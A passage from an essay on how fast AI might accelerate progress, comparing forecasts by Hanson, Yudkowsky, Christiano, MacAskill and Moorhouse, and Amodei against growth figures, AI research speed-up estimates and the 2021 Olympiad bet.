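Growth in world output shows no break from its earlier trend. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund forecast growth of 3.1% for 2026, which would double output in about 23 years if it continued. This agrees with Hanson's view in 1998 that even a brilliant technology takes a long time to move the whole economy. It is weaker evidence against his later forecast of a new growth mode, because he expected the fast sector to start small inside the old economy. AI spending has been growing like such a sector, though it is far from doubling every two weeks.

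### A century in a decade

The best-known claims about how much AI could speed up progress are now much milder than those of 2001. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. They reason that the amount of research done by AI is growing far faster than the number of human researchers, so total research effort will rise sharply once AI can do most of the work, speeding up progress even if ideas get harder to find.

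Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar forecast for biology and medicine in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expects powerful AI to achieve in five to ten years what people would have achieved in fifty to a hundred, and calls the result the "compressed 21st century". He rejects the idea that the world would change within seconds or days, for largely the same reasons as More: experiments on cells and animals take a fixed time, some data do not exist yet, and laws and habits change slowly.

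| What goes faster | Speed-up | A century at that rate takes |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress at Anthropic, measured in 2026 | about 2 | 50 years |
| Technology as a whole, forecast by MacAskill and Moorhouse | 10 | 10 years |
| Solutions to famous mathematical problems, counted in 2026 | at least 70 | 17 months or less |
| Technology as a whole, if a century fits into a week | 5,200 | 1 week |

A century of progress in a decade would be the greatest upheaval in history, but it would still be 520 times slower than a century in a week. If the minimum in the table is right, even mathematics, where research doesn't have to wait for experiments, has so far fallen short of a century in a week by a factor of about 75.

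### How each side can read the record

More and Hanson can point to a long period in which AI was important but not superhuman, a possibility that Yudkowsky's dilemma of May 2001 left out. AI also improved fairly smoothly for most of that period. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress had been somewhat faster than before but without very large jumps, even though companies had trained much bigger models.

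Defenders of the fast scenario can answer that none of this concerns their prediction, which was about an AI that no longer needs its programmers. Nobody has built one. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers saw "signs of life". If so, the predicted period of one hour to one year has not begun, unless superhuman ability in mathematics is enough to start it. In that case, it began in the middle of 2026 and would end by the middle of 2027.

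That defence is legitimate, but it covers only what happens beyond the threshold. The fast scenario also included a sudden jump across the threshold, with little warning. If Cotra is right about the present, AI already multiplies researchers' work by about ten, and it reached that point publicly, over a year or two, with researchers publishing estimates along the way. The remaining progress to the threshold might still be fast.

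### The exchange of 2021

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had helped develop methods for training models with human feedback, debated the speed of takeoff with Yudkowsky in November 2021. Christiano expected that before anyone built an AI able to transform the world, someone would build a slightly worse one that was already changing it a great deal. He thought investors would anticipate the profits and spend until no easy leaps in capability remained. Yudkowsky expected the most important abilities to arrive more abruptly, and thought that regulation and slow institutions might keep AI out of much of the economy until very late.

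Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a forecast on which they differed, because they had rather similar expectations for the next few years. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached it. Someone who had thought the two men equally credible should have come to trust Yudkowsky's view about twice as much as Christiano's. But both had thought the event unlikely, and ability can rise faster than expected without rising suddenly.

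Events have supported Christiano's view on money. Companies invested hundreds of billions of dollars in AI and earned tens of billions from it while it still needed people to direct its research. The gradual rise in AI's contribution to that research also fits his view. Lifland and colleagues test their model against a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November, which is a steep rise but not a sudden one.

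World output may provide the clearest test. Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year, a condition that Hanson's 2004 scenario narrowly failed. Doubling in four years takes average growth of about 19% a year, six times the present rate. Suppose that fully automated research arrives in 2027 and that output then doubles in 2029 alone. To meet Christiano's condition, output would have to double between the start of 2025 and the end of 2028. If it grew by about 3% in each of the first two years, it would have to rise by nearly 90% over the next two. The forecasts of Lifland and colleagues therefore point towards a fast takeoff by Christiano's measure if factories and robots follow AI quickly, and towards a slow one if the physical economy takes another decade to catch up.

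The most informative measurement inside the laboratories would be the time AI takes to go from multiplying research work by ten to multiplying it by a hundred. Christiano's view implies that this would take many months, with several companies at similar levels, while Yudkowsky's allows one company to do it in days. METR's visit to Anthropic lasted eleven weeks, so a takeoff lasting days could begin and end between two such assessments.
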